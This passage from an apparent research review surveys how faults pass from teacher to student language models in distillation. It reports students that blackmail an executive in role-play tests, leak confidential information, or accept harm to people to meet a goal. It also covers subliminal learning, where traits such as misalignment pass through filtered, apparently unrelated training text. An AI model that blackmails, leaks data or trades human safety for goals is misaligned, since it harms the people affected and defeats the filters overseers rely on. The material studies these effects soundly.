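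A low blackmail rate can also mean that a model failed to notice the opportunity. This is probably why OLMo 3 itself never blackmailed, since its reasoning almost never mentioned the possibility. The same explanation doesn't fit Flash, which, after training on OLMo's answers, noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to take it.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT data to the OLMo prompts, and which model answered them made little difference. The team suspects that something specific to Gemini's prompts is responsible. Those prompts may give a student no guidance on how to respond to rejection, or they may draw unusually frustrated answers from the teacher. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Flash's base model showed more distress than OLMo's after training on the same OLMo data.

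### Deleting examples or replacing their answers

The team next looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it tried the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. For each fault, it then trained Flash on four versions of the data.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the fault? |
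|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| Deleted | OLMo's | No |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

The first and third rows show that the answers to these 5 to 7% of prompts determine the outcome when they are included in the training data. But the last row shows that deleting Gemini's answers to these prompts has almost no effect. The student's responses still express doubt that it is 2026, even though none of the Gemini answers left in its training data mention a date.

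Replacing faulty examples removes them, as deleting does, but also gives the student several hundred demonstrations of the right behaviour in the situation where the fault would appear. In an invented example, suppose that a student's rate of doubting the date is a weighted average of the 40% rate in its 734 date examples and a 35% general tendency picked up from the rest of the text. If the general tendency counts for as much as 100 examples, the student will doubt the date 39% of the time. Deleting the date examples leaves only the general tendency, so the rate drops to 35%. Replacing them with answers that never doubt the date lowers it to 4%.

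This account explains why replacement works. Adding 660 honest answers about China corrected the Llama student in much the same way, without any deletion. The general tendency still needs explaining, namely how 9,266 answers that mention no date could make a student doubt what year it is.

The team also tried other selections, including refusals and answers that mentioned being in a simulation. None affected date confusion more than expected for their size, but almost all affected blackmail. The smallest was 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or OLMo had refused. Using Gemini's answers to those 89 prompts and OLMo's to everything else increased blackmail.

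The team's explanation for blackmail is that the student inherits Gemini's tendency to role-play and so acts out the blackmail story. This is plausible, but the result for the 89 refusals doesn't fit it well. Perhaps the refusals overlap with the role-play examples, since people often use role-play to get around a refusal. The blackmail results were also noisier than those for date confusion, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

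### Which explanations survive

The team lists seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The table gives the evidence on each for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the fault, and any SFT data would bring it out | Weakened, because OLMo's answers did not bring it out |
| The prompts encourage the fault, whoever answers them | Weakened, because the same prompts produced students with and without it |
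| The prompts never cover the situation, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining | Weakened for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning | Weakened, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as its pretraining text describes Gemini | Partly weakened, because one Gemini identity should bring all three faults together |
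| The student works out what sort of assistant would write these answers, and such an assistant has the fault | Open |
| Some examples show the fault too mildly for a filter to catch, and the student generalizes from them | Open |

For distress, the hypotheses about prompts and pretraining remain open as well.

The team mixed Gemini's and OLMo's answers at random in various proportions. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while blackmail emerged with fewer of Gemini's answers. The team calls this mild evidence that the student is inferring a kind of assistant. The result seems to fit the other open hypothesis equally well, because a larger share of Gemini's answers also means more mild examples. To distinguish the two hypotheses, someone would need to find the mild examples and show that replacing only those removes the fault.

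### Distress passes from Gemma to Qwen

The independent researcher's replication followed in July 2026. It is also an informal report that used models as graders, but it used public models, and the researcher released the code and trained weights. For the distress experiment, generating the teacher's answers cost about $3 and a training run cost about $30.

The teacher was Gemma-3-27B and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which is from a different model family. Gemma answered 20,000 prompts of the kind in OLMo's SFT data. A grader then removed the 1,011 examples with any negative emotion, even those scored 1 out of 10. The student trained on the rest still averaged about 0.68 on the distress scale, well above a control student trained on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. A much stricter filter, which combined the judgements of several grading runs, removed 1,988 examples but lowered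 the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs.

An average below 1 out of 10 is mild, and most of the rise came from replies that scored 1 or 2. But a few of the filtered student's replies were unmistakably distressed, such as "My mind is going around the drain". Longer replies give a model more chances to sound upset, but the students of Gemma also scored higher than the control student per character.

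This seems to contradict the Google result, in which the teacher hardly affected distress. The choice of teacher may explain the difference, because Gemma-3-27B was the most distressed model that Soligo and colleagues tested and so gave a student more to inherit. Flash's base model may also have been so prone to distress after pretraining that it hid a small effect of the teacher.

The researcher also tested whether the Qwen student was distressed because it had come to think it was Gemma. The idea was that its pretraining text might have described Google's models as gloomy. The researcher deleted every answer containing a word such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained the student again. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. Thinking it was Gemma therefore does not seem to explain the distress in this pair of models, although the test did not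 cover date confusion or blackmail.

### Blackmail passes to Nemotron but not to smaller students

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed the executive essentially every time. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained as an assistant. The researcher selected the 844 prompts that involved role-play, about 4% of the 20,000. He or she deleted them from one version of the data and, in another, had them answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead of Gemma. As an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B blackmails only 2% of the time.

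| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The 25.8% is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 21 to 31%, so the drop to 8.7% is well outside the variation between runs. Replacing 4% of the answers undid about four fifths of the rise. This result also rules out fine-tuning in general as the main cause, since the last student was fine-tuned just as much and most of its text still came from Gemma.

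The agreement with Google's result is impressive given that the teacher, the student and the replacement answers all came from different models. The discovery is only partly independent, though, because the researcher tried role-play after reading that it had mattered for Gemini. In a new case, a developer would have to guess which kind of example to replace, and few would think of role-play when trying to prevent blackmail.

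Two smaller students did not inherit the fault. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in 0 to 1% of attempts after training on Gemma's answers. It did engage with the scenario. In one transcript, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a colleague a warning about strategy. Nemotron, by contrast, sometimes considered using the affair as leverage even when it decided against blackmail.

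Llama-3.2-3B, the base model that had picked up Qwen's censorship, blackmailed in at most 1 of 30 attempts. This is weak evidence about inheritance, because the model could barely carry out the test. In an early version, it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of every character in the story. In a later version, almost half of its answers turned into gibberish.

Assistant training may not always protect a student from its teacher's faults. It may have protected GPT-OSS from DeepSeek's censorship, but in this experiment the trained assistant, Nemotron, inherited the fault and the base models didn't. Nemotron is also much larger than the two base models, and it blackmailed occasionally before the experiment, so the experiment may have strengthened a tendency it already had.

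Nobody has reproduced the result on date confusion. The researcher tested a range of Gemma and Gemini models for the fault, using 64 documents for each, and found no cases, even in Gemini 3 Flash. If a model doubted the date 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no cases in 64 attempts would be only 4%. So either the fault is rare in these models or the documents were poor at triggering it. In a quick test, a commenter on the Google DeepMind report saw Gemma models disbelieve the date, but not much more often than a Qwen model did.

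### Other attempts at filtering

Rosser and Lee, supervised by two members of the Google team, tried deletion on more ordinary habits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most habits, including a liberal lean and presenting both sides of an issue, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined a word like "feeling" with "valid", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

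Rosser and Lee's filters could find bad examples. When they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A model used as a filter found 97% of the bad examples, and deleting the examples it flagged brought the rate down to zero. Deletion also worked for refusals. It can work when a fault comes from one identifiable source.

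Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits belonged to an assistant character that OLMo had learned before SFT, and that almost any chat data would bring it out. Training on coding problems alone did produce a liberal lean, but they used a small sample and a light form of fine-tuning, and their student model gave a usable answer only about half the time. Their explanation also can't fully explain Gemini's faults, since a general assistant character would have appeared regardless of where the answers came from.

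Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found something similar with agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated roughly 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, with some harmful steps included on purpose, such as slowing down another user's program. Dixit trained Llama-3.3-70B on these records, then ran it on a test from the same Anthropic suite in which a model can leak confidential information.

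| Llama's training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Deleting the harmful steps did not reduce the rise, while writing new records removed nearly half of it. Dixit concludes that the harmful intention is spread throughout each record. Deleting steps may also have left odd gaps, though it is not obvious why gaps would encourage leaking. Each figure comes from 1,000 answers to a single prompt, so a differently worded test might give a different result. Blackmail stayed below 3% whatever data was used, which is a reason not to treat the tests in this suite as measures of one underlying trait.

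People may miss the text responsible for a fault even when it can be found. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Machine-learning researchers who studied 64 of them predicted the change in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, which suggests that many of them contained clues the researchers had missed. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so ordinary training data should be easier to judge.

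## Traits carried by unrelated text

A developer has to find the examples behind a trait before deleting or replacing them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described training text that seemed to contain no such examples. Their student models acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

### A favourite animal learned from numbers

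Cloud and colleagues give an assistant, the teacher, a hidden instruction that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student, a second copy of the same assistant without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers, usually about 10,000. Researchers then ask the student 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal.

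In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report that students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems. They also fine-tuned teachers to be misaligned in many situations and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from their output. Students trained on the remaining numbers also became misaligned.

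The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent elsewhere. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B (cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes). It also largely failed between different base models. Numbers from GPT-4o had almost no effect on Qwen, which suggests that they don't contain a code for "owl" that any model could learn from.

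### Text that contradicts the teacher's preference

Number lists are unusual training text, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. Another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to the animal. They then trained a student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and a control student on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

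In another version, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named that animal than the control student did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
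| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Student models trained on insults about dolphins, written by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins, picked up that preference about as strongly as students trained on the teacher's sentences about microscopes. Frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause this, because a control student was also trained on the insults and its preference barely changed. A second judge found softened or reversed insults in less than 0.5% of the examples. This is good evidence that what the insults said does not explain the effect, although no person checked the full set and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

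*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying example, from an experiment that an AI research system designed and ran. The system fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, then kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A student trained on these answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a control student. But the training text covered the same subject as the test. The safe answers may have left out warnings, or given some risks too much or too little emphasis, in ways a single judge would miss. The paraphrases are better evidence for subliminal learning because their content was fixed in advance.

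### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, that step cannot go against the teacher's change. This result holds to first order, which means ignoring terms that contain the product of two or more small changes to the same model, and it holds whatever the training inputs are about.

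Call the shared weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta, x)$ be a model's outputs on input $x$, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $Jd$. With squared error, the student's loss is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta, x) - f(\theta_0 + d, x) \rVert^2$$

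At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is $-J^\top J d$. Training moves the student in the opposite direction, by a step $s$ whose size depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$d \cdot s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change is never negative, so the two never point more than 90 degrees apart. Each training input adds zero or a positive amount to the average, so the total is zero only if the teacher's change made no first-order difference to its output on any training input.

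The same argument works for soft distillation, except that the square is replaced by the variance of the changes in the scores behind the token probabilities, which is also never negative. Hard distillation has the same effect on average, as long as nobody filters the teacher's text.

To get from weights to behaviour, suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small step of gradient descent on some loss, such as one that falls when the model names owls more often. Then $d$ points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Since the dot product of $s$ and $d$ is never negative, to first order the student's step cannot raise the loss, and it usually lowers it.

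### An example with two weights

Consider a model with two weights whose output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The teacher's weights differ from the student's by $(1, 0)$. The input $(1, 0)$ stands for a question about owls, and the only training input, $(1, 1)$, stands for a request for numbers.

On the training input, the teacher's output is 1 higher than the student's. Both weights affect that output equally, so the student raises both. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step is $(0.1, 0.1)$, whose dot product with the teacher's change, $(1, 0)$, is 0.1. Training stops when the outputs match, after a total change of $(0.5, 0.5)$. The student has gained half of the teacher's change to the first weight without training on the owl question.

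| Test input | Change in the teacher's output | Change in the student's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), the owl question | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −0.5 |

The theorem covers the overall direction of the change in weights, but not every behaviour that depends on them. In the last two rows, the student acquires a tendency on $(0, 1)$ that its teacher lacks, and it moves the opposite way from its teacher on $(1, -2)$. The choice of training input also matters. If the only training input were $(0, 1)$, the teacher and student would already agree on it and the student would learn nothing.

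Now suppose the student has a different base model, and its internal layout turns the same request for numbers into $(-1, 1)$. To raise its output by 1, it moves by $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Its first weight has gone down although the teacher's went up. In the proof, the two models now have different matrices, $J_S$ for the student and $J_T$ for the teacher, and the part of the dot product that comes from the teacher's change becomes

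$$\eta\,(J_S d) \cdot (J_T d)$$

If the student and teacher share a starting point, the two factors are equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. Otherwise, the product can be positive or negative. The student will also correct any disagreements with the teacher that predate the teacher's change, but a control student does that too.

The theorem doesn't explain an effect as large as 48 points. It covers only one small step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands, and it allows for a step that barely moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change. Strictly, it doesn't cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that differs only by a hidden instruction has the same weights as the student. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning from fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the theorem's assumptions.

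### Which tokens carry the trait

An early explanation was token entanglement. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them in, so some tokens' representations have to overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" may therefore also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087", and Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that this works in both directions. A teacher that favours owls would write "087" more often, and a student trained to write "087" would come to favour owls.

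Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that students still learned the preference when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. They proposed divergence tokens as the explanation instead, meaning the positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. In an invented example, an owl teacher and a cat teacher both continue a list with 412 and 533, but the owl teacher then chooses 654 and the cat teacher 617, so only the third number gives a student evidence of which teacher wrote the list.

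Such positions are rare, but Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left them out of the loss. This fits the theorem, because a position where the trait doesn't change the teacher's output contributes nothing to the dot product. The next section describes an attempt to remove divergence tokens from ordinary reasoning data.

The order of the numbers may not always matter, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia base models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Similar tests on trained assistants had removed nearly all of the transfer. At least a very small student can apparently learn a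 good deal just from which numbers its teacher overuses.

### A steering vector in the student

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but not how training on numbers makes a student prefer owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on activations, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it reads a text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift a model's behaviour towards a trait.

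They measured the average shift that the hidden instruction to love cats causes in the teacher's activations, treated that shift as a steering vector, and tested it in two ways.

- When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, students trained on its numbers learned almost nothing about cats.
- When they added the vector and dropped the instruction, students did learn the preference.
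- Training shifted the student's own activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Undoing that shift removed over half of the student's preference, and adding it to an untrained model produced the preference without any training.

A steering vector also acts rather like a small change in weights, which helps explain why a theorem about weights is roughly right for a teacher that was only given an instruction.

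The account explains why students learn a preference for some animals and not others. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how strongly the animal's vector could steer an untrained Qwen with how much of the preference a student learned from numbers, and found a rank correlation of 0.75. Four vectors, including those for rabbits and giraffes, could not steer the model at all, and no student learned those preferences. Students trained on the output of a teacher steered with a random vector also learned that vector, but it had no visible effect on their stated preferences.

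It also suggests why the effect rarely crosses between models. The same vector influences both what a model writes about cats and which numbers it generates, but the link between them depends on that model's internal layout. Steering Qwen towards a trait made it better at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with that trait, while steering OLMo in the same way made it worse at predicting them.

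*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. The researchers used a student trained on numbers to read the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often. Much of the shift came from a part of the student's change that was the same for every input, which is what a steering vector would produce. The student's favourite colour or style did not affect the pictures.

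In Qwen, neither adding nor removing the vector reproduces the full effect of training. Most of the evidence also comes from teachers given a one-line instruction, and a single direction may not describe a broadly misaligned teacher as well.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on public models use LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

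$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning changes a million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 trains only 16,000.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning produced no effect, and the researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

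Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this conclusion is wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did the fully fine-tuned student.

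They think restrictions on training favour simple changes to a model, and that a general preference for cats is simpler than memorizing thousands of lists. Other restrictions had the same effect as a low rank. At rank 256, a student trained on 10,000 lists barely changed, but a penalty on large weights made it learn about as much as a rank-8 student. Training on more distinct lists should also discourage memorizing. At high ranks, students that went through the same 10,000 lists 40 times learned less than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice.

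Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their percentages indicate how much transfer is possible more than how much is typical. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that full fine-tuning protects a student from transfer. Commercial training runs use far more text than these experiments.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Blank et al. found that it needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Nief et al., Tang et al. and Feng et al. produced it with plain gradient descent, usually by raising the learning rate. Blank et al. tried one of these setups and could not reproduce the result.

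Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appears only when the test resembles the training. The wolf student that reached 50.4% was given Qwen's default instruction, which names the model as Qwen, in both training and testing. With no instruction at test time, it named wolves in only 12.9% of answers, about the same as students trained with other instructions. Turning on the LoRA weights only where the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Feng and colleagues used the default instruction throughout, so their tests neither support nor contradict this finding.

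Training data can carry a trait that a student trained on it doesn't pick up, so testing one student can't show that the data is harmless. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that makes a set of number lists most probable. In theory, no instruction should make the lists more probable than the one the teacher was given. In 18 of 20 searches, the result named the teacher's preferred animal, such as an instruction describing "a profound love for cats". The search also worked on lists that hadn't passed the preference to a student. That student could pick up the preference when extra tokens were added to its instruction during training, or when only the part of the model that represents individual tokens was trained.

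### Students that learn a related trait

Most of these studies check only whether the student acquires the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also checked for related ones. They trained students on text from teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours, 30 cities or 30 animals, and measured how much the log-probability of each possible answer rose. Training on text from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

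The teacher's own answer gained the most out of 30 candidates in 24.7% of 900 cases, about seven times as often as chance would predict. When another answer gained more, it was often closely related to the teacher's. Similar traits tended to rise together early in training, and the differences between them grew later.

In the two-weight example, the student also gained a tendency that its teacher lacked. A developer who tests a student for one specific fault could therefore miss a similar one.

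Zhao and Zhong tried to predict the whole pattern of transfer in Qwen2.5 in twelve settings. Predictions from steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with what students learned. Two scores based on entangled tokens did much worse, with correlations of −0.13 to 0.44. A steering vector therefore seems to explain what students learn better than entangled tokens do, at least for simple preferences.

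### How much pretraining the models must share

Models with the same base share, among other things, their random weights before pretraining, their pretraining text and its order, their size and their architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these using Pythia and OLMo, two families of public models with versions that differ in only one or two respects. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated under many settings, and counted how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did.

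| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 points |
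| Pretraining text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| **Larger differences** | | |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The middle column would rarely exceed about 6% by chance, so some transfer took place in every row. None of the shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough to keep the student from moving against the teacher, not that it is required.

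However, students that shared everything with their teacher gained far more than the rest, and the median gains leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. Sharing the initial random weights helped considerably in Pythia but not in OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more. These are also small base models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters. In larger assistants, Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer across base models, as Schrodi and colleagues had earlier.

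A model's ability to pass on preferences as a teacher was separate from its ability to pick them up as a student. At some points in pretraining, a model passed them on well but picked them up badly, and at others the reverse was true. Swapping the roles of two models could considerably change how strongly preferences transferred.

### On-policy distillation

Tang and colleagues found that preferences transfer even in on-policy distillation, where the text can't contain hidden traces of the teacher's preferences because the student writes it. They fine-tuned a Pythia teacher on invented documents that present an animal, such as the bear, as people's favourite. The student continued ordinary passages, a filter removed any text that mentioned the animal or used related words, and the teacher scored the rest.

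Students learned the preference in fewer steps than with numbers. A few hundred passages, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Repetition was a poor substitute for new data in hard distillation, but here the student learned from the teacher's probability for every possible token.

The teacher's next-token probabilities can reveal the trait even when its text doesn't. The biased teacher ranked words related to its animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. A filter that checks only the text would miss this. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's top ten tokens and removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student shared a base model, though other words related to the animal may have carried it.

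The amount of bias passed on also depended on how the teacher acquired its preference. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about equally biased but passed on much less of that bias. Tests of a teacher's opinions therefore don't fully predict what its students will learn.

### Phantom transfer across base models

In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues claimed in *Phantom Transfer* that a much stronger form of transfer occurs between models from different developers. Each teacher favoured a country, a religion or a politician, and wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers. Even after filters removed answers that referred to the favoured subject, students from Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI acquired the preference in nearly every combination the researchers tried, while control students did not.

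The theorem can't explain this. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, which link subtle patterns of wording and framing to a particular country or person. Any model could then pick up the signal, whatever its internal layout.

Critics think the text wasn't free of the subject. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) asks, in an aside based on a screenshot of other researchers' work, whether the filters missed related words, such as "rain" or "fish and chips" for London. According to Feng and colleagues, a later investigation by Casademunt, de la Fuente, Engels and Conmy found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. Feng and colleagues' own results agree. Draganov's team had conceded in an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, that the text keeps associations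 with its subject and so "isn't strictly subliminal". Students in that work sometimes learned a related preference, with some that trained on text favouring Stalin coming to favour Lenin instead. Zhao and Zhong's students also learned related preferences.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because both attribute the transfer to associations that many models share. They disagree about how visible those associations are. A better filter might remove associations that a careful reader can spot, but no reader could find any sign of owls in a list of numbers.

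Conmy also trained Llama on Qwen's answers and Qwen on Gemma's. Those students inherited censorship and distress from teachers with different base models, and faint associations of the phantom kind could explain why. A good test would be to repeat Gisler and colleagues' paraphrase experiment with a teacher and student from different families, because the teacher in that experiment controls only the wording.

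## Moral priorities when a task conflicts with human safety

Most of the experiments on unrelated text tested for favourite animals, and transfer between different base models was usually weak. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a model will accept harm to people to reach a goal, which is closer to a moral priority. The student models learned from correct answers to science and reasoning questions, and had different base models from their teachers.

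### Choosing between a goal and people's safety

The main test comes from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). The model runs an operation such as a farm or a delivery fleet and must choose between two options. One meets its goal but puts people at risk, such as a 5% chance of minor injuries. The other is safe but falls short of the goal. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. In a control set, meeting the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Control pragmatism is the share of control scenarios in which the model accepts that damage. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% on harm avoidance and 0% on control pragmatism.

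Models that choose the harmful option can usually identify it as harmful when asked. Simhi and colleagues found that models' ratings of which option was more harmful broadly matched people's, yet GPT-4o avoided harm in only 44% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided it in 96%, but it accepted damage to objects in only 13% of the control scenarios.

### Teachers with opposite priorities

Tang and Yen made two teacher models by fine-tuning copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 sentence openings with opposite endings. One opening was about a change with a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each model's internal activity towards the opposite ending, so it had to learn the intended ending strongly enough to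 produce it despite the push.

A third copy, trained on endings about neutral matters such as units and page margins, scored about the same as the original. This check was important because the answer format had caused most of the increase in harmful choices in an earlier pilot. Training a model in that pilot to agree with statements describing bad traits raised its share of harmful choices from 47% to 74%, while training it in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality raised the share to 65%.

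The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of ManagerBench scenarios, the unaltered one in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding one in 56.3%. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every teacher had answered correctly, with one correct answer from each. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral's Ministral and IBM's Granite, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Students trained on the unaltered teacher's answers served as controls. The researchers also repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teachers.

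### Harm avoidance in the students

Qwen2.5's score on new science questions rose from 37% to between 55 and 58%, whichever Qwen3 teacher it learned from. Ministral also improved, while Granite, which started at 60%, gained only 2 to 4 points. But harm avoidance depended heavily on the teacher. The transfer ratio in the last column is the gap between students of the two altered teachers divided by the gap between those teachers.

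| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 teachers** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 0.88 |
| Ministral | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 0.48 |
| Granite | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.75 |
| **Mistral teachers** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 0.51 |
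| Ministral | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 0.22 |
| Granite | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.01 |

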